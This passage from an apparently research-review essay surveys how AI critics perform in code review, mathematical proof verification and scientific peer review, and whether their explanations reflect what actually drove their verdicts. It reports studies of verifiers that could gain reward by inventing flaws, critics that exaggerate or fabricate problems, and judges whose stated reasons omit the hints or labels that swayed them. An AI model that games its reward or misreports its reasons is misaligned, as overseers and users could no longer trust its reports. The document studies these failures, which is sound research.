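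The replies that Lin and colleagues studied are more informative because developers often gave reasons. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to. In 43.3% of those rejections, or about a quarter of all the comments with replies, the problem did not exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a program would request new pages forever and labelled the problem critical. The developer replied that the server decided whether there was another page, so the loop would end. *SWR-Bench* (2025) likewise attributes most false alarms to missing context and ignorance of a project's conventions.

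Another 42.0% of the rejected comments were valid, but the developer had made the choice deliberately or preferred another style. For example, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a function, and the developer answered that the code was a prototype and didn't need it. The same omission could be a serious flaw in a finished product. A critic that cannot tell what the work is for will therefore produce nitpicks even when it reads the code correctly.

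These percentages cover only the comments that developers replied to, about 9% of those CodeRabbit made. They exclude comments that developers ignored or acted on without replying. A language model also classified most of the replies, although it agreed fairly well with people on a sample. The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month until the data ended in September 2025, so newer versions of the tool may do better.

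### Deciding which criticisms to report

If many comments are wrong or trivial, a reviewer can be more useful when it reports fewer of them. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let OpenAI's reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They argue that developers will stop using a tool that wastes their time. In their formula, the value of reporting a possible bug is

P(correct) × savings − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

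Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If 19% of comments are correct, as in the first base-rate example, the developer loses an average of 1.7 minutes per comment. If 82% are correct, the developer saves an average of more than 42 minutes per comment. A correct nitpick that saves only 2 minutes is still a net loss of 3 minutes, because checking it takes 5.

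How many false alarms are acceptable depends on who uses the critique. Trębacz and colleagues accept more of them from critics that score a model's work during training, where the priority is to catch as many errors as possible. But they warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy an oversensitive critic may become overly cautious.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a code reviewer in which several agents look for bugs, verify them to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The system reported problems in only 31% of changes under 50 lines, so it does not criticize every change. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is weak evidence that the rest were worth reporting, since an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, and a nitpick can be correct. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's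 code changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool.

A program can sometimes test an alleged flaw in code by running the critic's own fix. Jin and Chen built a filter that overrules the critic if the fixed program behaves exactly like the original or fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct. It also let through slightly more buggy programs, 1.2% instead of 0.8%. In 82 of the remaining cases, the original and fixed programs gave different results. The written requirement supported the fixed version in 57 of those, so the critic was right and the label was wrong. The filter resembles the repair test for driving flaws, except that it checks whether the repair changes the program's behaviour instead of a person's verdict.

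A critic that can run code may not test its objections. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run the programs it reviewed. The agent rejected every buggy program but also 18% of those labelled correct. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it ran any commands, it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, so it did not confirm that the original failed.

### Training a second model to reject invented flaws

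Most criticism cannot be tested by running anything. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, worked on one such case, mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. In the first version of its training, the reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's:

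score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

A verifier could therefore earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the problems. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained generative reward models on verdicts alone.

Shao and colleagues addressed this problem with a second critic, the meta-verifier, which reviews the verifier's critique. Experts graded critiques on whether the problems they named were real and whether those problems justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these grades. The verifier's reward became the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade and by a factor that checked only the critique's format. If an expert and the verifier both give a proof 0.5, the score reward is 1, even if the verifier invented a gap in the argument. A meta-verifier that detects the invention gives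 the critique 0, so the total reward is 0. Nitpicks can also lose reward, because a trivial omission does not justify giving a proof 0.

The average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. But the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from critiques that get higher grades without being more truthful. Grades from experts who had not seen the meta-verifier's assessments would be better evidence.

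Shao and colleagues also used this division of work to label new proofs. The verifier critiqued each proof many times to increase the chance of finding a real problem, and repeated meta-verification removed invalid critiques. A proof received full marks only if no valid problem remained, and a lower score only if enough critiques giving that score remained. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The process relies on the assumption that checking a flaw is easier than finding one, which Saunders and colleagues had made about human raters.

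Unlike the training that Wang and colleagues proposed, meta-verification does not compare a critique with the reasons a rater gave for a verdict. A critic can therefore get credit for a real error that the rater missed, such as the doubled dose in the leaflet summary. But a high grade shows only that the flaws are real and serious enough to justify the score, not that they led the expert to give it.

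## Evidence from scientific peer review

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers read it, list its weaknesses and recommend accepting or rejecting it. An editor, or an area chair at a large conference, then weighs the reviews and the authors' replies and makes the decision. Many AI conferences and some journals publish the reviews, and conferences often also publish the area chair's explanation of the decision, called a meta-review. Peer review is a good test of model-written critiques because experts wrote the criticisms for a real decision, that decision is on record, and a model can criticize the same paper.

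However, the record does not show which weaknesses mattered. Reviewers list typos alongside fatal errors, and a committee may accept a paper despite a long list of complaints.

The decision also depends on who makes it. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The committees disagreed on 26% of all the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. These figures are consistent with each committee accepting about a quarter of the papers. Committees that picked a quarter at random would have rejected three quarters of each other's choices, so the decisions were not arbitrary. But for many papers, a different committee would have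 made the opposite decision about the same flaws, so a critique of the paper alone cannot fully explain the decision.

Many reviewers now use models, so the verdicts in recent reviews may not be independent of the model-written critiques compared with them. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote about a fifth of all reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference.

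### Scientists' ratings of single criticisms

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate both human and AI reviews, rather than treating the human reviews as the right answer. The scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The submitted version of every paper was public, so the models could read what the human reviewers had read.

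The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the supplementary files and the authors' code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Each could make at most five criticisms of a paper and had to support them with quotations. The human reviewers had no limit and made 8.8 criticisms on average.

The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant or not significant. For criticisms that were at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

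| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more false criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant, while the other two models' leads could be due to chance.

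Limiting the models to five criticisms may inflate their scores, because they can leave out weak points, while a person who lists everything lowers their average. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2's was at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, a less impressive result than 60% against 48%. Kim and colleagues instead think the limit puts the models at a disadvantage. In a later automated test, they raised GPT-5.4's limit from five to fifteen, and the share of good criticisms did not fall. But the model that graded that test was much more lenient than the scientists, passing 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on nearly the same set of papers.

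The ratings of significance are also the least reliable part of the study. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

In their written comments on the weaknesses of the AI reviews, the scientists complained most often that a model did not know what a field considers normal (54 of 260 comments). GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper lacked the detail outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the researchers keep them internally at CERN and nobody expects them in a paper. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In 37 more, a model had said that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution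 study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for doing so.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models inflate minor issues. This can be true even though the models received high ratings for significance. The ratings concern the average criticism, while the comments are about particular ones, often where a model had made a real but small problem sound serious.

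The study cannot show which criticisms decide whether a journal accepts a paper. The journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the sample contains none that a flaw kept from being published. The scientists also counted a criticism as significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, and many flaws that meet this standard would not lead any editor to reject a paper. A model may also have detected a decisive flaw but left it out because it could list only five criticisms.

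### How much reviewers repeat one another

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms. It matched human labels on 92.7% of a test sample, and the researchers corrected the results for its errors.

One model made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, while a second human reviewer made 25.8% of them. The model therefore reproduced a reviewer's concerns about as well as another expert did, though both missed most of them.

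Models were more likely to comment on the same parts of a paper as people than to make the same criticisms. One model commented on the same part of the paper as 64.2% of a person's criticisms, compared with 43.8% for a second person. Together, the three models commented on 83.0% of the parts that people had criticized, but made only 46.3% of the criticisms. They made 59.2% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated highly.

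The models' reviews were much more alike than the human ones. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two different models matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two different people. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, because longer lists have a lower maximum score. Two identical lists of five different points form 25 pairs, of which only five match, so they score 20%. Two identical lists of nine points would score 11%. The models averaged about four points each, so 21% is close to the highest score they could get. The human reviewers reached a bit more than a quarter of their maximum, so the difference is still large after accounting for length.

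If three models identify the same flaw, that is weak evidence that people would object to it too. Their agreement may be little more informative than a critique from one model.

Of the models' criticisms, 26% matched nothing in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, nearly the same rate as for the matched criticisms, although fewer of the correct ones were highly significant. Counting every unmatched criticism as an error would therefore penalize many valid ones.

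### What models and people emphasise

*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Mind the Blind Spots*, compares the kinds of weakness that models and people write about. Its human criticisms come from area chairs' meta-reviews of 676 papers that ICLR rejected. A meta-review usually repeats only the points that the chair thought important, so these criticisms are more likely than those in individual reviews to have affected the decision. The paper sorts each point by its subject, such as the method or the experiments, and by the quality in question, such as validity, clarity or novelty.

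The eight models tested matched the chairs' categories poorly. The best one scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 means that a model and the chair raised exactly the same categories, or 0.40 for weaknesses alone. The models often praised papers for novelty but rarely criticized a lack of it, while the chairs did so regularly. The models also listed a similar number of weaknesses from paper to paper. All eight models are now old, and the study has no human baseline.

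Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini with the human reviewers of 1,441 papers. They also found that people emphasised novelty and clear presentation, while the model emphasised rigorous experiments and technical implementation. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), every model tested raised bad writing less often than people did, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

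*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human reviews of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used software to group all the criticisms into 14 themes. This more recent comparison found a different contrast, with models more often complaining that a paper lacked comparisons with competing methods and people more often raising computational cost. Both frequently criticized novelty and clarity. But the study compared themes across all 300 papers together, so if people question the novelty of one paper and a model questions the novelty of another, it counts novelty as a shared concern.

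Ghosh and colleagues examined which part of a paper each criticism drew on. Authors put their main argument in the body of a paper and secondary details in an appendix, which is often long. When four current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed ICLR papers, 62% of their criticisms drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in reviews that people wrote for ICLR 2021 to 2024, before such models were common. The older GPT-5 stayed below 30%, so this tendency has grown as models have improved. People concentrated on the first five pages, where authors set out their aims and main idea, but the models almost never criticized these pages.

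The 62% includes any criticism that used the appendix at all, for example to point out that a number there contradicts an equation in the main text. Only 14% of the models' criticisms came from the appendix alone, compared with 4% of the human ones. The models' criticisms also came from a different sample of papers, which had longer appendices. Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the criticisms were correct. They say many were valid but object that such points rarely engage with a paper's main contribution.

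The share of appendix criticisms in human-written ICLR reviews rose to 27.6% in 2026, after the newest models came out. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are copying points from models. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove it. If reviewers are copying, models will appear to match them better each year, even if the models get no better at identifying what people care about.

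### Critical flaws and minor ones

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested whether reviews catch serious flaws or only small ones. They collected human reviews and reviews by five automated systems for 600 papers from three AI conferences. For each paper, they pooled every flaw that any review named. A model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then checked each flaw against the paper, removed the false ones and labelled the rest as critical, such as a method that invalidates the results, or minor, such as a typo.

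| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 31% | 25% |
| Reviewer2 | 64% | 47% |
| DeepReview | 35% | 23% |
| TreeReview | 25% | 32% |
| CycleReviewer | 22% | 18% |
| SEA | 20% | 21% |

One system found twice as many critical flaws as the human reviewers, one found about as many, and three found fewer. Reviewer2 also made few false criticisms (about 3.6%), although the check missed some. The specialised systems were not always better than a plain prompt. On a sample of 60 papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 69% of the critical flaws when asked once for a review.

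A critic can raise these scores by adding flaws to the pool. Suppose the human reviewers of a paper name four critical flaws, and a model misses all four but names six others that pass the check. The model scores 60% because it found six of the ten flaws in the pool. Its review may be excellent, but the score is no evidence that the model can identify the flaws that led people to reject the paper. The labels are also uncertain, because experts who repeated the severity ratings agreed with Gemini only weakly (0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

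They also found that human reviewers identified a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by about five percentage points. None of the automated systems showed a significant difference. The human reviewers may have found the flaws that led to rejection, or reviewers who disliked a paper may have looked harder for reasons to reject it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

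### Why the comparisons disagree

Studies can seem to disagree about whether models match human reviewers, surpass them or miss what they care about. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

| Study | Compared the models with | What had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Each human reviewer of the same paper | The complaint and the part of the paper | A model made 27% of a person's criticisms, another person 26% |
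| Shin and colleagues | The area chair's explanation | A broad category | The best model scored 0.37 out of 1 |
| Phan and colleagues | Verified flaws from people and models | The flaw | Systems found 20% to 64% of critical flaws, people 31% |
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | Human criticisms of 300 papers, taken together | A general theme | Many shared themes, with different emphasis |

A model's score depends most on which set of flaws its review is compared with. A true criticism that no person made lowers the score when the reference is the area chairs' criticisms, but raises it when researchers pool the flaws found by people and models. Current models make many such criticisms, so the same review can score poorly against one reference and very well against the other.

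Reviews match more easily when they are compared by broad category, because two reviews can both question the validity of the experiments and have nothing else in common. Even the low score that Shin and colleagues found therefore overstates how much the reviews agree on specific flaws.

Differences between models explain some of the rest. Older models and GPT-5-mini, a small model, neglect novelty most clearly, though not all older systems do. Phan and colleagues found that 62% of human statements about novelty described the work as new, compared with 83% of SEA's and only 41% of DeepReview's. DeepReview was the only one of the five systems that searched the literature, and it is hard to tell that an idea is old without knowing where it appeared before.

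Phan and colleagues examined the content of reviews by older, specialised systems and concluded that they apply much the same standard to good and bad papers. By contrast, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez examined overall marks from three newer, general models, all of which marked accepted papers higher than rejected ones. A model can, however, give a paper a low mark without naming the flaws that led to its rejection. The difference in marks may also partly reflect revisions. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove notices of the decision from the papers, which suggests that the accepted ones were final versions, already improved in response to the reviews. Shin and colleagues left out accepted papers because of such revisions.

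### The weaknesses that decided the outcome

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) identified the weaknesses that area chairs treated as decisive in 48 AI safety papers from three conferences, 24 accepted and 24 rejected. Models extracted 670 separate concerns from the reviews, the authors' replies and the chairs' explanations. They labelled each concern by the chair's final view of it, for example as resolved, an acceptable limitation, or a decisive reason for rejection. The rejected papers had 79 decisive concerns, about three each.

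Jin then ran four public review systems, two of them with two different models. A criticism fully matched a human concern if fixing one would also fix the other, and partly matched if the two described the same kind of problem but differed in scope. Both full and partial matches counted. Another pass over the reviews identified the criticisms that a system presented as decisive.

| System | Model | Decisive concerns found | "Decisive" criticisms that the chair also found decisive | Criticisms of accepted papers presented as decisive |
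|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Claude Opus | 68% | 33% | 49% |
| Reviewer that revises its draft | Claude Opus | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Step-by-step reviewer | Claude Opus | 22% | 17% | 37% |
| Single prompt | GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 25% |
| Reviewer that revises its draft | GPT-4o | 37% | 36% | 55% |
| Team of agents | GPT-4o | 31% | 18% | 10% |

The two best systems found about two thirds of the decisive weaknesses, compared with 44% of all the human concerns about the rejected papers, so they were better at finding the concerns that mattered. With the same prompt, replacing Claude Opus with GPT-4o reduced the share of decisive weaknesses found from 68% to 26%. GPT-4o is long out of date, and current models may do better than either model.

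The systems were much worse at identifying which of their own criticisms were decisive. At best, 36% of the criticisms they presented as decisive matched one of the chair's decisive concerns. The single-prompt reviewer with Claude Opus made about 11 criticisms per paper and treated about half of them as decisive, whether or not the conference had accepted the paper. Such a review would probably contain the reason for a rejection, but a reader would have trouble picking it out.

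The systems often found a real concern and exaggerated it. In one accepted paper, a human reviewer had written that the main measure "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate concern that the authors later resolved. The single-prompt reviewer treated this as a fatal flaw because, according to its review, the estimator did not approximate what it was supposed to measure. On another paper, three systems recommended rejection, as the chair had. One of them identified all three of the chair's decisive objections to the paper's content, while another identified none and criticized the notation.

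A fourth decisive reason for rejecting that paper concerned how the discussion with the reviewers had gone, so no critic that reads only the paper could have found it.

Of the evidence from peer review, these results come closest to testing whether critiques identify the flaws that drive human judgments, but they have several weaknesses. The sample is small and covers one subject. Models did most of the labelling, and for most of the systems they had to infer from the wording whether a criticism was meant as decisive. As in the studies of stated reasons, a critic gets no credit for a flaw that every person missed. There is also no human baseline, because the chairs chose the decisive concerns largely from what the human reviewers had written.

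An area chair's explanation is also only a stated reason, but it probably deserves more trust than most because the chair has just read several arguments about specific flaws and has to defend a decision in writing. Better evidence would come from cases where authors repaired one flaw during the discussion and a reviewer then changed their recommendation. Such cases would resemble the repair test, although authors usually answer many objections at once.

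*PaperScorer* (2026) uses a coarser version of Jin's comparison. A model reads the human reviews and the chair's explanation, then gives a low grade to an AI review that names only minor weaknesses and misses the critical one.

### Withdrawing criticisms that fail a check

One remedy for models that exaggerate and sometimes invent flaws is to make them reconsider their criticisms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, built EquiReview-R, a system that takes a finished review and tries to settle each criticism in it. For each one, the system collects the strongest evidence for and against it in the paper and writes down what would settle the question. It then keeps the criticism, narrows it, merges it with another or withdraws it. For example, if a review says that the researchers used their test data to choose a model, the system looks for the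 passage that explains how they chose it. If the passage is merely unclear, the system reduces the accusation to a request for clarification.

The system then searches for flaws that the review missed. It searches once without the existing criticisms and once with them, to find subjects they don't cover. It also classifies the review as finished, needing more work, or needing a human expert.

Zhang and colleagues compared EquiReview-R with E3, a system designed to find as many flaws as possible, on 271 new papers. They also gave E3 extra computation to match EquiReview-R's. The middle columns of the table show the share of papers with at least one serious error of each kind.

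| System | Serious criticism that should be withdrawn or narrowed | Serious flaw missed or left unsettled | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 15.5% | 14.4% | 17.6 |
| E3 with extra computation | 17.3% | 13.7% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 8.1% | 12.5% | 12.9 |

EquiReview-R roughly halved the share of papers with an unjustified serious criticism, and it missed no more serious flaws than E3 did. Extra computation alone made E3's reviews longer but no more accurate. Removing the step that reconsiders criticisms raised the share of papers with an unjustified one to 14.2%, so most of the benefit comes from that step. This differs from CriticGPT, where reducing false claims also meant making fewer real ones.

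Three versions of GPT-5.6, not people, judged these results, and they may share the blind spots of the system they were judging. The two main judges agreed only moderately on how serious a criticism was (0.52), and the third had to settle 30% of the cases. Automated grading was far more generous than the scientists in the study of *Nature* papers, which is a reason for caution about the exact rates here. It is less of a reason to doubt the comparison between systems, since the same judges graded every system without knowing which was which.

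Zhang and colleagues call a flaw serious if it could change one of the paper's main claims or the credibility of its main test. Their check can remove false criticisms, but it doesn't use any information about what a committee would care about. After the check, the average review still contained about 13 criticisms, while the area chairs in Jin's sample rejected papers for about three reasons each.

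## Whether a critique reflects the critic's own verdict

A critic that gives its own verdict can misreport its reasons, as people do. For example, a critic might mark down the leaflet summary for its length but write that the dose is doubled. A pharmacist would agree with both the low mark and the stated reason.

A developer who reads the critique will believe that the critic checks doses. If the critic's marks are then used to train another model, that model will learn to write short summaries, whether or not the doses are correct. The critic's agreement with people offers little protection against this, because the two may agree only when the long summaries are also the wrong ones.

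### Flaws that a model detects but does not name

A critic can also respond to a real flaw without writing it down. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by using one model as both a discriminator, which scored how likely an answer was to contain any flaw, and a critic, which described a flaw. The same training covered both roles, so whatever the model had learned about an answer should have been available in both.

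The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the discriminator scored as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe flaw. The discriminator-critique gap is the quality of the answers chosen by score minus the quality of those chosen by critique.

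One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats a random pick from the same two. A perfect chooser wins 75% of the time, because half the random picks are the same answer and count as ties, each worth half a win. If choosing by score won a hypothetical 62% of the time and choosing by critique won 57%, the gap would be five points. A positive gap suggests that the model is better at identifying the worse answer than at explaining why it is worse.

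The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension. As the models became more capable, the gap for summaries stayed about the same.

The negative gaps probably arose because a person, or a program in the artificial tasks, rejected invalid critiques before they could affect the choice, while nobody checked the discriminator's scores in this way. The critic could therefore guess which digit of a sum was wrong, and a false guess would never count against a correct answer. However, the main measurement allowed the critic only one critique per answer. When people saw eight critiques of each summary, they chose better, but apparently still not as well as the discriminator.

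A positive gap does not prove that the model has detected a flaw it could name. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might judge a summary flawed because it recognises a contractor's writing style and has learned that this contractor's summaries tend to contain flaws. The style is not a flaw, so a critic would have nothing to report. They also compare the gap to telling cats from dogs, which people do easily without being able to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog.

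A gap of zero also would not show that the critiques reflect the critic's own verdict. The measurement compares how well two methods choose, not what they base their choices on. A discriminator that relies on length and a critic that points out wrong doses could pick equally good summaries.

### Later attempts to measure the gap

McAleese and colleagues studied the same question in code, training separate classifiers to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. The classifier's score was therefore a poor measure of what a model could detect, and they left this gap to future work.

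Other researchers have assumed that the gap is small enough to ignore. *CriticBench* (2024) measures a model's ability to critique by whether it correctly judges an answer as right or wrong. *RealCritic* (2025) objects that a poor critique can accompany a correct verdict, and this measure would count it as good.

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) compared how often models notice an error with how often they locate it. They took 450 correct solutions to math problems and had a model replace one step in each with a step that did not follow. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but their rates of identifying the altered step were 26 to 33 percentage points lower.

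Much of this difference may be due to luck rather than to errors that the models detected but could not describe. The same models reported an error in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions, so they were probably right only by chance about some of the faulty solutions in which they failed to locate the error. The models in these studies are all old now, so the size of the gap in current critics is unclear.

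### Labels that should make no difference

A critique may name a flaw that had no effect on the critic's verdict. Tapwal and colleagues tested for this by changing labels that should not matter and recording any changes in the verdict and the explanation.

Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was better in substance. Each pair had labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers hid the labels, showed them, swapped them, replaced them with uninformative badges, or showed the swapped labels first and then revealed the supposedly true ones.

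The researchers also varied the instructions. In the simplest version, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In another, it first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the strictest, it first wrote notes with quotations. The researchers then locked the notes, and the judge had to base its scores on them alone. In a further test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The table gives the range across the five models.

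| Instructions | Verdicts revised after the reveal | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with explanation | 76% to 85% | 4 to 11 points | 30% to 55% |
| Four criteria first | 76% to 82% | 9 to 14 points | 48% to 70% |
| Locked notes first | 5% to 22% | 0 to 2 points | 15% to 26% |

Asking for criteria made the judges more easily swayed by padding, perhaps because they could count the extra words as completeness. Locking the notes helped throughout.

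The revision rates probably overstate how much labels change verdicts. Judges given the simplest instructions almost never called a pair equal, so they had to pick a winner even between near-identical texts, and a slight influence could reverse that choice. With locked notes, judges called 82% to 94% of equal pairs a tie. In none of the five conditions was the judge asked to reconsider without new labels, which would have shown how many verdicts change anyway.

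Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels changed the explanations a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula is

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

where cosine similarity is 1 if the embeddings of two explanations point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A distance of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. In the padding test, the same measure gave 0.08 to 0.28. The larger figures may come from a different calculation, so they are poor evidence of how much the explanations changed. The paper also gives no confidence intervals for any of its results.

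An explanation can be stable without being faithful. If a label changed the verdict, a faithful explanation would have to change too and mention the label. Tapwal and colleagues describe stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

### Judges that do not mention what moved them

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, counted how often judges mention such labels. Six models each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers dated one text in each pair 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. The table shows results for five of the six judges. The shift is how much more often, in percentage points, a judge chose the first text when it had the newer date.

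| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift, creative texts | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier found that judges favoured newer dates and never acknowledged doing so.

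Gemma's 46% is a share of all its judgments, including those that the date did not change, so it does not show that Gemma acknowledged the date in nearly half of its date-driven choices. The judges also had to be brief, so they may have left out influences that a longer explanation would have included. These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such labels or more likely to mention their influence.

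### The dispute over hidden hints

Much of the evidence that models misreport their reasoning comes from similar tests. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. They keep the cases where the model switches to B and check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count it as unfaithful.

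In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that calling an explanation unfaithful because it omits the hint confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a model, so an explanation may omit the hint and still describe part of how the model reached its answer. In their main experiments, with three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava put those explanations through other tests.

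In one experiment, researchers replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have affected it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed explanations in many settings, and for 60% in one setting.

They also sampled many explanations for each question. With 16 attempts, the model Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases, which they take as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. But repeated sampling makes rare events likely. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A person who reads one explanation has only a 10% chance of learning about the hint.

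Zaman and Srivastava answer that extra attempts barely increased mentions of the hint when it was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares. They argue that chance mentions would have become more common for every kind of hint. This argument isn't conclusive, because if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would still be less than 2% after 16 attempts.

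Their causal test is more persuasive. They gave the model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it had written after seeing the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the part of the hint's effect that passes through the reasoning is the average of

p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, reasoning written without it).

For the professor hint, this effect was statistically significant for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence and was not just a justification added afterwards.

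The same could happen in a critique. The date 2025 might lead a critic to describe a text as more thorough, and that description might then lead the critic to prefer the text. The critique would have helped produce the verdict, but it would still mislead a writer trying to change the verdict, because swapping the dates would change it and making the other text more thorough might not.

The dispute is partly about terminology. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also calls the omission "incompleteness", but counts it as a type of unfaithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires a prompt's influence to reach the answer through the written reasoning. Its standard example of failure is a hint that changes the answer but barely changes the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) still scores reasoning by whether it acknowledges the hint. A critique that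 omits a decisive label leaves out a cause of the verdict, so it is less faithful to the critic even if the rest is accurate.

Deciding whether an explanation acknowledges a hint is difficult. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer in three ways. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% of the explanations as faithful. Adding a panel of model judges for the remaining cases raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7% as faithful.

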